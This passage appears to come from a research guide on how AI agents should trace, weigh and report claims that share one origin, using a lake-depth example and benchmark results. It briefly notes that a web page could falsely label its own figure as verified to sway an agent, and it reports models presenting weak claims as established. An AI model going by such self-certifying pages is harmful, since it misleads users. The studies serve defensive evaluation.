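Coordinated sources can also exploit a method that rewards accuracy. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of sources that tried to make one false value win against 25 honest sources, 20 of which were copiers themselves. Even 1,000 false sources failed when 999 of them copied everything from the other one. But four were enough when the source being copied was right about everything else and the others copied it 80% of the time, because their good record on other facts made the false value more credible. Falsifying five values in this way took more than 700 sources, so an isolated false claim from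 an otherwise reliable group is the hardest to detect.

Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text for signs that journalists use, such as who owns each outlet, which agency it credits and how close together the stories appeared. An ownership register could connect two newspapers whose articles share no sentences. But common ownership doesn't prove that they coordinated a particular story, and Bara notes that even separate origins can depend on an earlier, unrecorded source.

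## How should an agent weigh and report claims that share one origin?

The figure of 212 metres for Lake Orn in the encyclopedia entry (E), the newspaper article (N), the book (B) and the review (R) comes from one unsourced sentence. An agent that has worked this out still has to decide how much the four documents support the figure and what to tell the reader.

### When two sources count as independent

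Journalists have a rule of thumb for this, the two-source rule, which counts independent sources and not publications, as Metales and colleagues note. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give a version that a program can apply. Every document has a set of origins, which the program finds by following its sources back as far as they go. Two documents are independent only if neither set is empty and the sets don't overlap:

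```
independent(u, v) =  origins(u) is not empty
                and  origins(v) is not empty
                and  origins(u) and origins(v) have no member in common
```

Whoever applies the rule also decides which end points count as origins. If only documents with data count, the sets for E, N, B and R are all empty. If an unsourced statement also counts, each set contains the first version of the encyclopedia entry, so the sets overlap. Either way, no two of the four documents are independent.

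The sets must not be empty, because an empty set can't overlap with anything. Nobody knows where the travel guide's writer found the figure, so the guide's set is empty. Without this condition, the guide would count as independent of every other document just because the agent had failed to trace it.

He and Yu call the rule conservative. A single shared origin makes two documents dependent, even if one of them has further evidence. Suppose one atlas takes a lake's depth from a 1950 survey, and another relies on the same survey and a new one from 2020. The atlases fail the test, although two surveys support the depth. An agent can avoid losing the second survey's evidence by counting the distinct origins behind all the documents together, two in this case, instead of counting pairs of independent documents.

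In another respect the rule isn't strict enough. Two surveys with separate records may have used the same badly calibrated sonar. Bara points out that separate datasets can sample the same population. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for AI agents, also warns that a missing link in a graph of sources doesn't prove independence. So when two sets of origins don't overlap, the agent should write that it found no common origin.

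There is little evidence on how well the independence rule works in practice. He and Yu designed it for agents that keep long-term memories of their users, and tested their wider system on 24 hand-written cases. The program stopped or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and kept all five supported ones, while a simpler check of source labels let 18 of the 19 unsafe statements through. But the test didn't involve a language model, and the program didn't trace full graphs of sources, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rule works.

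### A discount for related sources

The rule treats dependence as all or nothing. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes a sliding scale. Sources that share an author or an upstream document form a group, and each source in a group of *m* gets a reduced weight:

```
weight of each source = 1 / (1 + r × (m − 1))
total weight of group = m / (1 + r × (m − 1))
```

Here *r* is a correlation between 0 and 1. It measures how strongly the sources tend to be right or wrong together for reasons other than the truth of the claim. For the four Lake Orn documents, the weights are:

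| r | Weight of each document | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

At *r* = 0.5, the total can never exceed 2, however many documents join the group, because it approaches 1/*r* as the group grows.

A middle value would be right if four people had each read the lake's depth off the same sonar chart. They would share any error in the chart, but each might also misread it differently, so four readings would be somewhat better than one. In the Lake Orn case, however, each writer copied a finished number, so the right value is 1.

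Wu does not claim that the formula is exact between the two extremes, and did not estimate *r* from data or test the grouping. Bara later proved that the formula is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of reports is equally correlated. For yes-or-no reports, it slightly overstates how many independent reports the group is worth. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports, each right 65% of the time, are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, where the formula gives 1.88. At a correlation of 0.6, the exact value is 1.27 and the formula gives 1.36.

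Finding *r* is the bigger difficulty. Bara could measure it for the invented companies, whose true revenues were known, by having a small language model estimate revenue from the same memo up to 32 times. When Bara combined 32 estimates as though they were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. Allowing for the shared memo raised this to at least 85%, and also allowing for errors the model tends to repeat brought it to about 95%. Bara's estimates imply an *r* of about 0.81, so 32 readings of one memo are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A research agent would probably gain similarly little from having several copies of a model read one page.

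For ordinary web pages, nobody knows the correlation *r*, and *SCAFFOLD* notes that the formula doesn't directly apply in that case. An agent can then take *r* as 1, the cautious choice, and put sources it couldn't trace into the same group. If it treated the travel guide as a separate source, the total weight for 212 metres would double from 1 to 2.

### When the origin has no data

Even a total weight of 1 is too much for the claim of 212 metres. The depth survey that found 187 metres also has a weight of 1, so an agent that compared the totals would treat a measurement and a sentence someone added to an encyclopedia as equally strong evidence.

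The discount estimates how many independent reports a group is worth. It doesn't measure how good one such report is. In Wu's scheme, that comes from a second number, the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a source would make the statement if it were true divided by the chance that it would do so if it were false. For a group of equally reliable sources that all agree, the calculation is:

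```
log-odds after = log-odds before + total weight × log(likelihood ratio)
```

A report that is right 65% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. A blind guess has a ratio of 1, because the guesser is equally likely to make the statement whether or not it is true. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a guess adds nothing whether its weight is 1 or 4. Bara proves more generally that reports derived only from one piece of evidence can't contain more information about the truth than that evidence does.

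An unsourced sentence may be more than a guess, so it deserves some weight, but the agent can't estimate how much. It is safer to report the number of origins and, separately, the number of those origins that have data. These counts are one and zero for 212 metres, and one and one for 187 metres.

Adding up weights also ignores sources that had the chance to support a claim and didn't. In Wu's example, two sources support a claim that had a 20% chance of being true beforehand. If the agent consulted three equally reliable sources in total, the probability rises to about 39%. If it consulted six, the other four count against the claim, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. A source that doesn't support the claim counts against it only if that source would be expected to address it. A page that a search failed to return isn't evidence against the claim.

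### Passing the verdict to the model that writes the answer

An agent can get all this right and still lose it when another model writes the report. Jiao and colleagues tested which information prevents that, using 30 of the LaunderBench scenarios in which several confident pages repeat one weak source. GPT-4o-mini had the worst record in the main test, so it had the most to gain:

| Information added to the pages | Weak claims presented as established, out of 30 |
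|---|---|
| The citation graph | 22 |
| The list of origins | 6 |
| The model's own written diagnosis | 4 |
| The verdict that the origin is weak | 0 |

The model did worse with the graph on the melting point of Karneth bronze. It hedged when it saw only the pages, but called the figure established when it also had the graph. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help much either. When Jiao and colleagues asked for it on all 100 scenarios, without mentioning sources, GPT-4o-mini's failure rate fell only from 96% to 89%. Other models needed less help; GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stopped making the mistake once instructed to trace the claim.

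The researchers then separated the two jobs. One model read the pages and wrote a short briefing and a record with four fields: the value, the type of source behind it, whether anyone had verified it independently, and the reason for this verdict. A second model wrote the answer from the briefing and the record without seeing the pages. Four OpenAI models wrote answers about 100 weak claims in three versions of the test:

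| Model | Weak origins it recognised | Accepted: own briefing | Accepted: own briefing and verdict | Accepted: Claude Opus's briefing and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognised 97 of the weak origins when asked, yet accepted 76 of the claims after writing its own prose summaries of the pages. The summaries usually left out the weakness, and adding the verdict as a separate field put that information back. When Claude Opus supplied the verdicts, which were all correct, the four models together accepted none of the 400 weak claims and all 384 well-supported ones.

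The answering models followed wrong verdicts just as readily. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the verdicts, it wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 weak claims as having independent sources. The four models accepted the claim in 159 of the 164 resulting cases and in none of the 236 cases where the verdict was right. Passing on a verdict without the pages therefore makes the answer depend on the model that produced the verdict, because the answering model can't check it.

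Developers should test that model on sound claims as well as weak ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly classified all 100 weak claims but only one of the 96 well-supported claims. Nine of the 20 models tested made no mistakes on either kind, including inexpensive ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Even a perfect score on this test is limited evidence, because many of the weak pages contain explicit statements of their weakness. Haiku did much worse in the rewiring test, where every page had neutral wording, so it might also misjudge pages like the Lake Orn entry.

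Keeping the record's contents intact matters more than how they are worded. A fixed English sentence with the same contents worked exactly as well as a structured record. When Opus instead wrote a free-form briefing that had to explain the evidence, the four models still accepted no weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 sound ones because Opus sometimes added new doubts. Each test relayed only one claim, so how well verdicts are preserved in a report with dozens of claims is untested.

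### What a warning should contain

"This claim may be unreliable" gives a reader no way to judge the problem or fix it. A useful warning has four parts:

- **End point:** where the trace stopped, and whether that document has data.
- **Independent origins:** how many there are, and how many have data.
- **Untraced links:** any step that the agent inferred or couldn't follow.
- **Contrary data:** any primary source that gives a different answer.

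For Lake Orn, the agent's record could look like this:

```
Claim:                Lake Orn is 212 metres deep
End point:            encyclopedia entry, first version; no data, no source
Independent origins:  1 found, 0 with data
Untraced links:       newspaper probably copied the entry (not cited)
                      travel guide's real source unknown
Contrary data:        depth survey, 187 metres
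```

The reader of the report needs a shorter version beside the figure:

> Several publications give the depth as 212 metres, but the ones I could trace lead to an unsourced encyclopedia entry. The only survey I found measured 187 metres.

The parts should stay separate because each can change independently. A new survey might agree with 212 metres, which would remove the contrary data but still leave the encyclopedia's contributor without a source. The design by He and Yu similarly uses one status for a claim's support and independent markers for conflicting, outdated or withheld information.

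The agent should fill in the record from its own trace. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models weigh a message differently depending on its stated source, even when nothing confirms that source. A web page could exploit this by describing its own figure as independently verified.

A warning also shouldn't imply that the claim is false. If the survey didn't exist, the figure of 212 metres would only be unverified.

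### Withholding a claim or stating its basis

An agent with a weak claim can leave it out or state it with its basis. LaunderBench counts both as correct because neither presents the claim as established. Its results therefore can't show which serves readers better.

The cautious models mostly stated the basis for a claim. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus did not call 28 of the well-supported claims established, but all 28 answers still included the value and the fact that the sources agreed. These answers expressed more doubt than the figures deserved, but they gave readers the right figures, which readers would not have learned if the models had withheld them.

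Under Jiao and colleagues' policy, an agent may assert what it has direct or verified evidence for. It should attribute a first-hand report to whoever made it, hedge a report that has passed through intermediaries, and mark its own inferences. For Lake Orn, the agent could write "a survey measured 187 metres" and "an unsourced encyclopedia entry gives 212 metres", but not "the lake is 212 metres deep".

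Leaving a claim out makes sense when the report doesn't need it. If the lake's depth is only background in a report on trout, the agent can delete it along with the warning it would need. If the user asked about the depth, omitting the 212-metre figure would do harm, because the user will probably see it elsewhere and may mistake it for a correction of the survey.

Wu's system can also decline to give a conclusion, but there is no measure of how much that helps, because the evaluation left out every case in which the correct answer was that the evidence didn't settle the question.

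### One good measurement, repeated many times

A rule that demands two origins would reject a depth measurement that ten textbooks took from one careful survey, even though the survey is good evidence. The agent should report such a figure as coming from one survey that many books repeat, and should use "independently confirmed" only for figures with at least two origins that have data.

Jiao and colleagues' original record had no label for a claim with a single good source. Its labels covered two or more independent primary sources, a single *unverified* origin, circular reporting and "unknown". They added a field for the number of independent sources to the version they released.

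Models can fill in such a field fairly well. In a separate test, the researchers replaced one of the copies in each of 30 weak scenarios with a genuine primary record, so that the right count was one. Thirteen models gave the right count in 25 to 30 of the scenarios. Some of them had more trouble when there was no genuine record and the right count was zero. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "none" in only three of 30 such cases. Nobody has yet tested whether a model given a count of one then describes the evidence properly.

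### Strict rules and sound claims

Strict rules discard sound evidence, sometimes a lot of it. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. Suppose two sources each supply three reports, all six agree, and each report is right 65% of the time. If the reports err independently, together they should raise a claim's probability from 50% to about 98%. Using one report per source raises it to only 78%.

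Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without this instruction. They followed it perfectly, which raised their average squared error from close to zero to 0.044. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent. When the reports were full copies, it cut Haiku's error from 0.031 to 0.001, because Haiku normally counts copies as new evidence.

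A more careful note did almost no harm to any of the four models tested. It said that copies and rewordings add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. But it helped Haiku much less with full copies, reducing the error by only 0.003. Developers therefore have to test an instruction on the model they plan to use. They can do this without exact probabilities by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the instruction on questions whose answers they know.

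An agent can avoid most of this loss by using the strict rule only to decide whether to call a claim independently confirmed. The rule is too blunt for deciding whether to accept a claim at all, as the two-group rule that Metales and colleagues tried showed.

### Will anyone heed the warning?

Models usually follow a specific warning, though GPT-4o-mini sometimes missed the editor's note when its instructions didn't mention the strength of the evidence. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context (2026)* found that the choice of documents can steer an agent's decisions and that simple disclosure warnings don't prevent this.

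Verdicts on individual claims have worked better. Jiao and colleagues gave each answering model its own briefing, which was typically confident, along with a verdict from Opus that contradicted it. The four models followed the verdict every time, accepting none of the 400 weak claims. An agent should therefore attach a verdict to each claim and tell the writing model to consider it.

The evidence on human readers is thinner and less encouraging. PaperTrail, for example, lowered readers' trust in a model but hardly changed how much of its text they kept. No experiment has tested whether a warning about a shared origin changes what people believe or repeat. Until one does, it is safest to state a claim's basis in the same sentence as the claim, as in the Lake Orn example, because a reader can skip a footnote and a later model can drop it.

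### What tracing costs

Verdicts themselves are cheap to produce. In Jiao and colleagues' test, answering 1,000 questions directly with Claude Opus cost $12.80 at July 2026 prices, while having GPT-5-mini make the verdicts and a cheaper model write the answers cost about $1.50. GPT-5-mini could also have answered the questions itself, so the saving matters most when several reports reuse the same verdict.

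Those prices cover reading five short pages that somebody had already collected, but not searching for sources, opening long documents or looking for hidden copies, which make up most of the work in a real trace. No one has published a figure for the cost of tracing every claim in a report, and the objection that it would cost too much may well be right.

An agent can make tracing practical by tracing fewer claims. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes a system that searches the medical literature to make recommendations for a patient's case. Across 150 cases, it reduced an average of 576 papers to seven claims and three recommendations. An agent that traced claims only after such a selection would have seven to trace. If each trace involved 120 documents, as in the earlier four-step example, the agent could still have to open 840, though many branches would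 overlap. The selection favors claims with more support in the literature, so a widely copied claim may be more likely than others to reach the final seven.
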